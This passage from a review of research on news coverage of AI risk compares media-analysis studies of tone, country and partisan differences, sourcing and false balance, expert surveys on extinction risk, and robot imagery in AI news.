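The index is also a poor measure of alarm about catastrophe. A playful headline asking whether a chatbot will write your wedding speech could score higher than a sober report that a named scientist puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent. The nine features are not very consistent with one another either, with a reliability score of 0.587, where researchers usually look for at least 0.7. A language model checked whether each headline presented AI as able to escape human control. A separate count of those headlines would have been useful, but the index merges them with headlines about other dangers, including job replacement and discrimination.

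| Study | Sample | Growth in volume | Change in tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Sentences from 5,846 articles on 18 free sites | About sixfold | Danger language in 44.8 percent of articles, up from 37.7 |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines, 2023 only | Fivefold from January to May | No earlier period to compare |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines in ten newspapers | About fivefold | Anxiety index up 10.6 percent |

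All three studies, the most widely cited counts of AI news after ChatGPT, end on 30 or 31 May 2023, just as extinction risk became a major story. They include coverage of the pause letter but almost none of the coverage that followed the extinction statement of 30 May.

### Counts that reach 2025 and 2026

Later counts exist, but none appears to use a single documented method to follow coverage of extinction or loss of control from 2022 into 2026. For example, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) was published in October 2026, but the articles it uses end in September 2024. It found more cautionary stories in North America than in three other regions.

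*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) has the longest of the recent series, covering 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. The share of articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

This is about a 25-fold increase, but the search was very broad. The risk terms included "worry", "doubt" and "crisis", which are common in financial news, and they did not have to refer to AI. The results included an article about Harvard's endowment. Shen used a program to sort the articles into 18 topics and checked the 20 most typical articles in each. Only 165 of those 360 articles, or 46 percent, discussed a harm from AI at any length. As AI spread through business news, the count would have risen even if concern about AI in the newspaper had not grown.

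Shen then matched the topics to seven areas of AI risk. No topic matched AI safety and system failures, the area closest to loss of control. The newspaper did cover extinction, and one headline in the sample is about an AI pioneer who remains worried about it. But there were apparently too few such articles to form their own topic among the thousands about jobs, data centres, cybersecurity and politics.

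The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents reported in the media. According to the OECD, coverage of these incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. A related OECD analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. A record of incidents is not well suited to measuring coverage of human extinction, which has not happened, although the OECD also tracks hazards.

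Danish coverage of AI in business remained fairly positive in 2025. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that, of 498 hand-coded articles on companies' use of AI, 47 percent were positive and 32 percent were neutral. The search topic excluded most articles about catastrophic risk, so these figures don't show how the Danish press treats AI in general.

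The most recent count is in *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-measurement company CARMA. It analysed 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, drawn from 500 major outlets in 45 countries and territories. The share of positive articles fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent, while the share of negative articles rose from 13 percent to 28 percent. Negative coverage focused on topics including military use, lawsuits, misinformation and job losses.

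A doubling of negative coverage in about a year would be a larger change in tone than most of the changes measured around the launch of ChatGPT, but there are reasons for caution. The 2025 figures appear to come from a different set of countries, since CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes a sample of 12,000 articles from 37 markets. There were two categories for coverage that was neither positive nor negative, and between the two years one roughly tripled while the other halved, which may mean that CARMA defined the categories differently. CARMA sells this kind of analysis to communications departments, and the report gives no figure for coder agreement.

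Sanchis also comes closest to a recent count of catastrophic risk coverage. The report follows 16 storylines month by month from January 2025, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither was among the four most common in the first half of 2026, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but in 2026 attention moved to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The count ends in June 2026, three months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

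## Differences between countries and between political leanings

A worldwide average can hide that newspapers in one country warn about AI while those in another celebrate it. Most researchers who compare countries have looked at general tone or the kinds of harm journalists mention, and only one large comparison counts existential risk separately. Almost all the figures below come from articles published before 2025.

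### Caution in North American newspapers

Piper and Pearman compared English-language coverage in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They searched 12 news organisations for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They used a language model to list each article's three main topics and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among them. For comparison, they added 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region, for a total of 12,924.

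They then had two language models identify the moral of each article, meaning the lesson a reader might take from it, and reduce it to a few keywords. An article counted as cautionary if at least one keyword was on a list of 13, including "risk", "privacy", "fairness" and "safety". North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than those from the other regions. Words such as "greed" and "exploitation" were typical of North America, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more common elsewhere.

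North American journalists may be more negative in general. The models rated 33.1 percent of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the comparison articles from the same newspapers. In the other regions, the figures were 13 to 15 percent for AI articles and 15 to 25 percent for comparison articles. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the tone of each article, the gap in caution fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that most of the gap reflects a regional habit of negative reporting. After the adjustment, the Middle Eastern outlets were about as cautious as the North American ones, so the remaining gap comes from China and India.

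This adjustment may remove too much. The instructions asked the models how each article portrayed AI, not how negative the article was overall. If an American reporter writes a negative story because she thinks AI is dangerous, comparing it only with equally negative stories from India hides the concern that the researchers wanted to measure. The models also got these instructions for the comparison articles, which barely discuss AI, so it is unclear what the models were rating in those articles. The AI-specific part of the gap is probably between 5 and 15 points.

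Even a reliable measure of caution would be a poor measure of how the media cover catastrophic risk, because its keywords, like the dystopian frames of Cools and colleagues, also fit stories about job loss or biased software. Piper and Pearman found that negative coverage in North America clustered in stories about politics, law, media and entertainment, which suggests that much of it concerned near-term harms.

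### A category that mixes extinction with errors

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied which AI harms journalists mention. They collected articles from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find those that named a harm from AI. These 12,385 articles named 36,793 harms, which GPT-4o sorted into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 56 published lists of AI risks.

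Journalists in most of the countries wrote mainly about economic and environmental harms or about malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. The category closest to catastrophic risk is "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

| Country | Articles naming a harm | Share with a harm in the safety category | Largest source of articles |
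|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 20.1% | *Forbes* (10%) |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 18.9% | *The Guardian* (38%) |
| India | 1,255 | 14.8% | *The Times of India* (47%) |
| Australia | 561 | 14.4% | *The Sydney Morning Herald* (40%) |
| Israel | 266 | 21.4% | *The Jerusalem Post* (71%) |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.4% | *Daily Maverick* (72%) |

The category in the third column has five parts: AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, AI with dangerous capabilities, AI that performs unreliably, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. A report on a chatbot that makes arithmetic errors therefore counts the same as a report on human extinction. Because the researchers publish only the total, the column should not be read as a ranking of concern about catastrophe.

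The category also leaves out some catastrophic risks. The repository puts using AI to build biological weapons under malicious use, and handing key decisions over to machines under human-computer interaction. Coverage of catastrophic risk could therefore be higher than the share in the table. GPT-4o did very well on this category in a test against human labels, but the category combines different subjects, and even accurate labels don't separate them.

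Some differences between countries are also too small to interpret. With only 266 Israeli articles, the margin of error is about 5 points in either direction, so Israel's first place means little. The gap between the United States and India is large enough to be real, though it may reflect more reporting on faulty products.

### Existential risk in 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) avoided this problem in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* by giving existential risk its own category. They analysed 16,312 articles on the negative impacts of AI from 27 countries in Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania, and found existential risk in 7.24 percent of them, or about 1,180 articles. The share was 9.0 percent in both Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa.

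A language model did the labelling here too. In a test that included 38 cases of existential risk, it found 95 percent of them (its recall), but only 75 percent of the articles it labelled as existential risk really belonged there (its precision). If the same error rates hold for the whole sample, the true share is lower:

7.24 percent × 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 5.7 percent

This correction is rough because it is based on only 38 cases. The published instructions to the model also give the wrong definition of existential threats. This may be a printing error, but if the model received the wrong definition, the figures are less reliable than the test suggests.

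These are shares of articles about harm, so the shares of all AI news must be smaller. In the six-country study, about 40 percent of the AI articles that the researchers could download named a harm. If that proportion also holds for the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 2 to 3 percent of AI articles. A regular reader of AI news would see it occasionally, but it was far from a dominant theme.

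North American journalists may write more about AI's harms in general while giving existential risk a smaller part of that coverage. This would explain why the regional figures seem to contradict Piper and Pearman, who found North American newspapers the most cautious. If a newspaper publishes many articles about bias, job loss and copyright, a smaller share of its coverage will be about extinction, even if it publishes as many articles about extinction as newspapers elsewhere.

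### Left and right in American outlets

Political leaning seems to affect which dangers American outlets stress. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues classified American websites by political slant, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-leaning sites and 36 percent from left-leaning ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles from the right and 25 percent from the left. Economic and environmental harms were more common in articles from left-leaning sites, at 37 percent compared with 26 percent.

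The higher figure for discrimination on the right includes many articles that accused AI of bias against conservatives, or complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning sites wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A count of "AI bias" stories would combine these opposing complaints, so the higher figure does not mean that conservative writers worried more about the groups that usually feature in such stories.

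Within the safety category, right-leaning sites focused on extinction and loss of control. One article warned of AI "annihilat[ing] humankind in some sort of existential catastrophe". Left-leaning sites wrote more about unreliable products, including the claim that ChatGPT relies on crude safeguards that people can easily break. Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with quoted examples, not a count. They found no partisan language in coverage of safety, though they did in coverage of bias and misuse.

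Their 27-country study does provide a count, and it points the same way. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. The gap is small, and the samples may also be small. In the six-country study, right-leaning American sites supplied only about 460 articles. With a sample of that size, a share of 9.1 percent has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, more than the gap. The two studies also share researchers and methods, so they are not independent tests.

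The difference may owe more to the kinds of outlets sampled than to their politics. About three-quarters of the right-leaning articles in the six-country study came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, which publish a lot of political commentary. About a third of the left-leaning articles came from Mashable, which covers technology and popular culture. A site that reviews products, as Mashable does, has more reason to report their faults, whatever its politics. The study puts *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business in a separate right-of-centre group, so the right-leaning figures are weak evidence about the conservative business press.

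Research in other countries has had mixed results. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines in 2023. The American data end in October 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, so partisan differences may have changed considerably since.

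### Optimism in Chile, Africa and East Asia

Studies that include poorer countries generally find a more favourable tone there. Piper and Pearman report that Ittefaq, Zain and colleagues (2025), who compared 12 countries in *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence*, found North American news relatively negative. Bucchi and colleagues, who review this and other comparisons, report that journalists in richer and poorer countries write mostly about technology trends, business and the economy. Since ChatGPT's release, regulation, privacy and biased algorithms have gained attention in richer countries but stayed marginal in poorer ones.

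Bárbara Mota also found divergent narratives about AI in 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 by twelve newspapers, half in the Global North and half in the Global South. According to Freie Universität Berlin (2026), AI became a political subject in two steps, first with the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of personal data in election campaigns, and then with the release of ChatGPT. Coverage of AI and politics then grew more than sixfold in two years. The debates behind this growth were about disinformation, elections and regulation, so AI became political largely through near-term harms.

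News coverage of AI in Chile appears to have moved from concern to optimism, as Bucchi and colleagues say in the subtitle of their study of six news sites. They used a program to group the articles into topics by vocabulary, then counted words associated with emotions such as fear and trust. Before 2023, two of the three largest topics were the replacement of workers and new laws to deal with AI's risks. From 2023 to October 2024, the second and third largest were medical advances and uncritical stories of progress.

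But the results are less clear than the subtitle suggests. The largest topic before 2023 was AI's effect on creativity and human identity, and it scored high on joy. After ChatGPT's release, the largest topic was uncertainty about generative AI, including bans on ChatGPT by Italy and Samsung, and it scored high on sadness and anger. Chilean coverage therefore became gloomier if judged by its largest topic alone. Stories about medical advances also scored fairly high on anger and disgust, probably just because they mentioned diseases.

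Bucchi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier Chilean study by Valderrama Barragán and colleagues found no significant change in topics between 2008 and 2023. They attribute the difference from their own findings to their larger set of outlets and narrower, headline-only search. They also say that coverage before ChatGPT paid attention to "existential risks", by which they mean risks to jobs, government and human creativity, so a fall in that kind of concern doesn't show that Chilean journalists stopped writing about extinction.

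For *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, Sisanda Nkoala and colleagues examined 724 articles from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 36 percent appeared in technology sections and 19 percent in business sections. The researchers judged that optimism about farming, health care and small businesses outweighed the warnings, which were mostly about jobs, deepfakes and misinformation. This fits the 27-country study, in which Africa had the lowest share of existential risk coverage.

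In Taiwan, optimism about AI is partly tied to national interests. Kung (2026), in *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, analysed 988 articles on generative AI from four Taiwanese news outlets and found that journalists often linked the technology to the island's chip industry and national development. Slowing AI down would mean selling fewer chips, which is a plausible reason for journalists in a country that depends on those sales to prefer the progress frame, though Kung did not test whether it leads them to avoid catastrophic risk. Chinese media have shown a similar emphasis on benefits, at least in education. In a comparison cited by Bucchi and colleagues, Chinese outlets presented generative AI as a source of innovation in teaching, while outlets in richer Western countries raised concerns about cheating and fairness.

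The regional difference may have lasted into 2025. CARMA's analysis of that year's coverage found that European media were cautious, while media in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as an opportunity for development, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. This can be consistent with the Middle East's high share of existential risk coverage in the 27-country study, since journalists can be optimistic about AI overall and still mention extinction fairly often when they write about harm.

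### What a national figure represents

Many articles in these samples were not written for the country where they appeared, or by anyone who lives there. The French news agency AFP supplied 15 percent of the articles in the African study, and Reuters another 6 percent. Company and other press releases made up 9 percent, while African journalists and content creators wrote 29 percent. Ghana's *Yen* published an AFP report on critics who called Elon Musk's open letter on AI a "hot mess" of hype. A researcher who counts this article as Ghanaian coverage of catastrophic risk is partly measuring what AFP chose to distribute.

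Two of the African warnings that Nkoala and colleagues quote, one about AI's "growing dangers" and one that it could be "quite scary", appeared in Zambia and Uganda on 2 May 2023. The day before, news had broken that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was speaking publicly about AI's dangers, so these warnings probably came from abroad too. Chilean sites also reprinted material from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Shared material may partly explain why the University of Manchester reported the same sense of inevitability in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers.

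Language limits the comparisons further. Piper and Pearman's study represents China with the *South China Morning Post*, published in Hong Kong, and the state-owned *China Daily*. Both are in English, and *China Daily* is written largely for foreigners. The Indian sample has no newspapers in Hindi or other Indian languages, and the Middle Eastern one consists of two Emirati newspapers and Al Jazeera English. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, collected 24,827 articles from around the world, all in English. Neither the six-country study nor the 27-country one includes Latin America. These samples could easily miss a lively debate about extinction in Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese.

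Paywalls affect some studies more than others. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 percent of the 178,172 articles they wanted for the six-country study, because the rest were missing or behind payment or registration barriers. Piper and Pearman used Factiva, a commercial archive that includes subscription newspapers, and *The Wall Street Journal* was their largest North American source. Their North American sample consists of four prestigious newspapers, while the American part of the six-country study relies heavily on business and technology websites. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about how alarmed American journalists are.

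Language models add another source of error. The two models Piper and Pearman used showed only low or moderate agreement in how they ranked moral keywords, although human readers found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant. Both models come from American companies. If such a model classifies understatement in an Indian newspaper as approval, the error will look like a difference between countries. To test for this, readers from each country would need to label the same articles as the models, in the original languages, with extinction and loss of control as separate categories. A new comparison would also need to cover 2025 and 2026 and check for events that affect one country more than others, such as hosting an international AI summit.

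## Who is quoted, and the problem of false balance

Reporters shape a story partly by deciding whom to quote. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, an engineer at the company will probably describe a fault and a fix, a regulator will describe a gap in the law, and a campaigner will accuse the firm of releasing its product too early. Each offers a problem, a cause and a remedy, which make up most of a frame in Entman's sense. A reporter who keeps her own opinion out of the article still passes on the frames of the people she quotes.

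Researchers who study sourcing can count people, quotations or articles, and the results may differ widely. If five articles quote Elon Musk and five others each quote a different professor, industry accounts for one of the six people but half of the quotations.

### Industry sources before ChatGPT

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), the best-known British count, covers eight months of AI news. According to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?*, the sample was 760 articles from six outlets, and nearly 60 percent were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. People from industry made up 33 percent of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry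 and industry sources* (2018), instead gives 33 percent as the share of articles based on industry sources.

These figures date from a time when a typical AI story might have been about a smartphone or a running shoe, and they don't show who spoke about catastrophic risk. But 12 percent of the articles mentioned Musk, who was already warning about AI.

For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, the same research group then counted how often major news outlets had mentioned AI academics up to September 2019. The sample was the 150 most cited AI researchers at universities in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70 percent of the mentions, although they accounted for less than 10 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the researchers were never mentioned. The 16 percent with industry ties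 received 65 percent of the mentions.

Company press offices may have won this attention for their scientists, or companies may have hired academics who were already famous. British technology journalists also told the researchers that they tend to go back to anyone who speaks well, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets. A warning that a scientist gives one newspaper can therefore appear in many others, and anyone counting quotations would record each appearance as if another reporter had sought it out.

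### Sourcing since ChatGPT

Industry sources were still prominent in *The New York Times* in early 2024. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper called people from companies "AI experts", while one article described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert". Barakat does not report the number of articles, so it is hard to say how precise the percentages are.

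German newspapers and magazines quoted a more even mix. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) analysed 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar systems, published in ten of them between November 2022 and April 2024. It recorded 1,247 appearances by 860 quoted people. Business and science each accounted for about 30 percent of the appearances, and politics for 12 percent. If scientists whose research depends on companies or other interested organisations are counted as business, its share becomes 34 percent and that of science 26 percent. Musk and Sam Altman were each quoted more than 30 times, while 83 percent of the people appeared only once.

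Lüders and colleagues also sorted the experts by type of knowledge. About 41 percent had practical skill in building AI applications, 25 percent assessed the technology's effects on society, and 20 percent had scientific knowledge of how it works. The last group may be the most useful to a reader judging whether a warning about loss of control is plausible. These percentages are tentative because agreement between the two coders on this variable fell short of the usual standard.

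### Invested sources and favourable stories

In *Disappointment or hype*, Lilla Vicsek, Katalin Feher and Dennis Nguyen tested whether articles that rely on invested sources are more favourable to AI. Invested sources are people quoted about an AI product that they build, sell or are funded by, and the study includes university researchers who talk about their own systems. The sample was 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Three graduate students coded whether each article mainly presented benefits or costs, and their agreement was generally high.

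| Sources in the article | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested sources only | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The remaining articles in each row had no dominant valence. Articles that quoted politicians or former company employees also tended to stress costs. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which were mainly about costs. Human extinction came up in just a few articles, and mass job loss in five.

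The gap between 71 and 12 percent is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the sources made the articles favourable. A reporter who covers a product launch will quote the people who made the product and describe what it does well. A reporter who covers police use of facial recognition is more likely to quote a politician and describe harms. In both cases, the subject determines both the sources and the tone.

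The framing of a story can also influence whom reporters quote. According to *AI hype in journalism*, reporters covering automation used to rely on government officials, but turned to technology executives once "AI" became the dominant frame.

Another problem is that the bottom row of the table includes articles that quote nobody. The sample contains at least some opinion pieces, such as one in which the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell criticise hype. Writers like these can be critical without quoting anyone, so their articles don't show the effect of leaving out industry sources.

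Journalists can also disagree with their sources. Among articles that quoted only invested sources, 38 percent of those in *The New York Times* still stressed the drawbacks of AI, compared with 7 percent in *The Wall Street Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues read the critical articles closely and found that the reporters had voiced their own objections. Sources probably influence tone, but measuring how much would require assigning them to reporters at random, which no newsroom is likely to allow.

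### When the person with a stake gives the warning

The link between invested sources and favorable coverage may not hold for catastrophic risk, because some of the best-known warnings come from people who build the technology. The heads of three AI labs signed the extinction statement of May 2023. An article that quoted only them would rely entirely on invested sources but still be mainly about harms. None of these sourcing studies separates warnings of catastrophe from other criticism, so it is unclear how often this happens.

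An executive's warning may be especially credible, since companies rarely volunteer that their product could kill people. But it may instead serve the company, by implying that the product is extraordinarily powerful or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Reporters can't tell which is true from the quotation alone, but they can learn more by asking whether the company supports any specific limit on its own work and what it has done about the danger so far.

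People who play down the danger can have a stake too. An executive who dismisses fears of extinction as science fiction may want to avoid regulation, and an academic who studies bias may compete with AI safety researchers for money and attention. If a reporter mentions only the interests of people who warn of the danger, the sceptics will look more neutral than they are.

### Does false balance transfer from climate reporting?

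False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence or expert opinion favors one. Critics of climate reporting made the idea familiar. Nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, so a reporter who gives equal space to one of them and to someone who denies it makes the field look evenly split, even if both are quoted accurately. The usual remedy is to give each view space in proportion to the evidence, or at least to tell readers how expert opinion divides.

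Applying this to AI requires knowing how expert opinion is divided, but the main surveys asked different questions. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for one version of the question, which implies that a minority gave much higher estimates.

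O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking researchers for such forecasts hides uncertainty and diversity. In mid-2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning the problem of keeping AI in line with human values. Asked about AI overall, 87 percent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

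These results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3 percent figure therefore doesn't show that 97 percent of researchers reject extinction risk, nor does the 5 percent figure show that most of them regard it as the main problem.

The respondents to each survey may also have been unrepresentative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the estimates would be too high.

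AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, that only about 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. That matching median is good evidence that people already very worried about AI did not produce the result. But it also suggests that 5 percent may be partly a way of saying "unlikely but possible".

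AI Impacts also criticises the rival survey for a response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues put their rate at 7.6 percent because they counted everyone who started the survey, which was 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited. Only 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent, were analysed. In both surveys, the people who ignored the invitation may think differently from those who responded.

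*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent study, also found experts divided. From a list of 24 risks, 272 experts each chose the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, about half the leading figure. The five-year limit also excludes concerns about later catastrophes.

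The climate argument therefore applies only in part. There is no consensus on extinction risk comparable to the one on global warming, so quoting one worried expert and one sceptic is not in itself false balance. It becomes misleading if the reporter chooses someone who is nearly certain of doom and someone who sees no danger, because many experts hold views in between. Drawing sources from a single group can also misrepresent opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand. That audience was far more alarmed than the researchers surveyed in 2023, so a reporter who took it as typical would have been misled.

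The evidence on some narrower claims is lopsided. Surveys of AI researchers contradict both the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction and the claim that most researchers expect it. A reporter who presents either claim as one side of an open debate repeats the false balance of climate coverage.

Climate reporters had to convey whether a claim was true, while AI reporters have to convey how likely an outcome is. How much coverage a risk deserves also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A 5 percent chance of human extinction would justify a great deal of coverage, even though extinction would still be unlikely.

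O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that the press gives existential risk too much prominence, given that only 3 percent of researchers name it as their main worry. The available counts offer little support for this. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk appeared in roughly 2 to 3 percent of AI articles. The two percentages measure different things, and a few front-page stories can make a subject prominent without adding much to a count. But the counts don't suggest that coverage of extinction displaced other AI news before 2025.

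The two large surveys are also getting old. Researchers answered them in 2023 and 2024, before the rapid advances of the next two years, and their opinions may have shifted since. Nolan's 2026 report on an Anthropic researcher's resignation used an even older figure, from 2022. A reporter who gives a probability should at least say who was asked and when. Press critics made a related complaint about unquestioned figures in September 2026.

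### Should reporters disclose a source's ties to a movement?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology coverage, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without explaining which communities they come from. She means effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with it and grew up around the online forum LessWrong.

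Weiss-Blatt says that reporters rarely mention the movements' biggest funders: the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She also wants reporters to mention that the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. When a story raises fears of out-of-control AI, she wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work, though she doesn't ask them to reject every such warning.

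The request is reasonable, but there is little evidence that reporters fail to meet it. Weiss-Blatt looked for in-depth reporting on the movements and found little, but she does not count how many articles quoted their members or how many of those left out the connection. Such a count would be fairly easy to make for coverage of the pause letter, since its signatories are public.

Defenders of these groups can reply that they did much of the early work on catastrophic risk, when few others took it seriously. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Reporters looking for people with long experience of the subject will find many with ties to these communities, and those ties don't make their arguments wrong. This explains why reporters quote them, but it doesn't justify omitting the ties. Disclosure matters more when a source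 offers a personal judgement that readers can't check, such as a probability of extinction, than when the source points to a published experiment.

The labs and their critics share these ties. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, a reporter who discloses such influences on a campaigner should also disclose them for a chief executive, along with the executive's financial stake.

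The surveys raise the same issue. AI Impacts acknowledges ties to the AI safety community, but says it has little reason to please its funders because money for such work has been easy to find. O'Donovan and colleagues work in a university department that studies science and technology in society. They cite research in their field which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed, and they argue for scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology they assess. A short description of each team would help readers understand why one asked for a probability of extinction and the other asked an open question. It would also help readers to know if the news organisation itself takes grants from a donor who funds one side of the debate.

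## Robot pictures and human-like descriptions of chatbots

Readers usually see a story's headline and picture before any quoted source. If the picture is a metal skull and the headline says an AI "wants" something, they begin an article about software with a character in mind. Describing or depicting software as if it were a person is called anthropomorphism. The picture counts below end in October 2023, while the covers and headlines date from 2017 to 2026.

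### What the pictures show

Critics largely agree on which pictures are clichés. In *Better Images of AI*, a guide based on discussions with more than 100 experts, Dihal and Duarte (2023) advise against white robots, human brains, the colour blue, men in suits, the falling code of the *Matrix* films, and versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with one robot hand. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* also objects that most articles with robot pictures are about finding patterns in data.

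Counts of published pictures give mixed support to these complaints. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a program to sort pictures from AITopics, a website that collects AI news, into ten groups. It then reduced these to three frames: bringing AI closer to everyday life, setting humans against machines, and using colours and symbols for emotional effect. Pictures of robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

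Robots were much rarer in six German national newspapers and magazines. Researchers labelled 818 pictures from 589 of their articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle, comparing 2019 with the twelve months from November 2022. People made up 44 percent of the things pictured in the first period and 45 percent in the second, usually because the article was about them. Robots fell from 16 to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 percent. Only 8 percent of the later articles on generative AI had a robot picture.

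Robot pictures became a smaller share of the coverage, but their number nearly doubled because the newspapers published far more about AI. The percentages imply about 35 robot pictures in 2019 and 67 in the later period.

The two results probably differ because the German sample consists of prestigious print publications, which can afford portraits of the people they write about. The AITopics pictures also predate ChatGPT, so picture editors had no familiar chat window to show.

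Neither count separates out stories about catastrophic risk. Their pictures may be different because editors can't use a photograph of human extinction, as they can of a chief executive in a profile. *Robots and Code* (Krause, 2024) examines the pictures that German newspapers and magazines used with stories on "AI risks and dangers" from January to September 2024, and notes that science-fiction imagery is particularly noticeable in stories of this kind.

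### Why editors keep choosing robots

Reporters rarely choose the pictures that run with their stories. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, says that a separate department usually picks them on a tight deadline, from stock image libraries that offer little except robots, blue brains and code. She says these pictures have changed little in 10 to 25 years, although the technology has changed rapidly.

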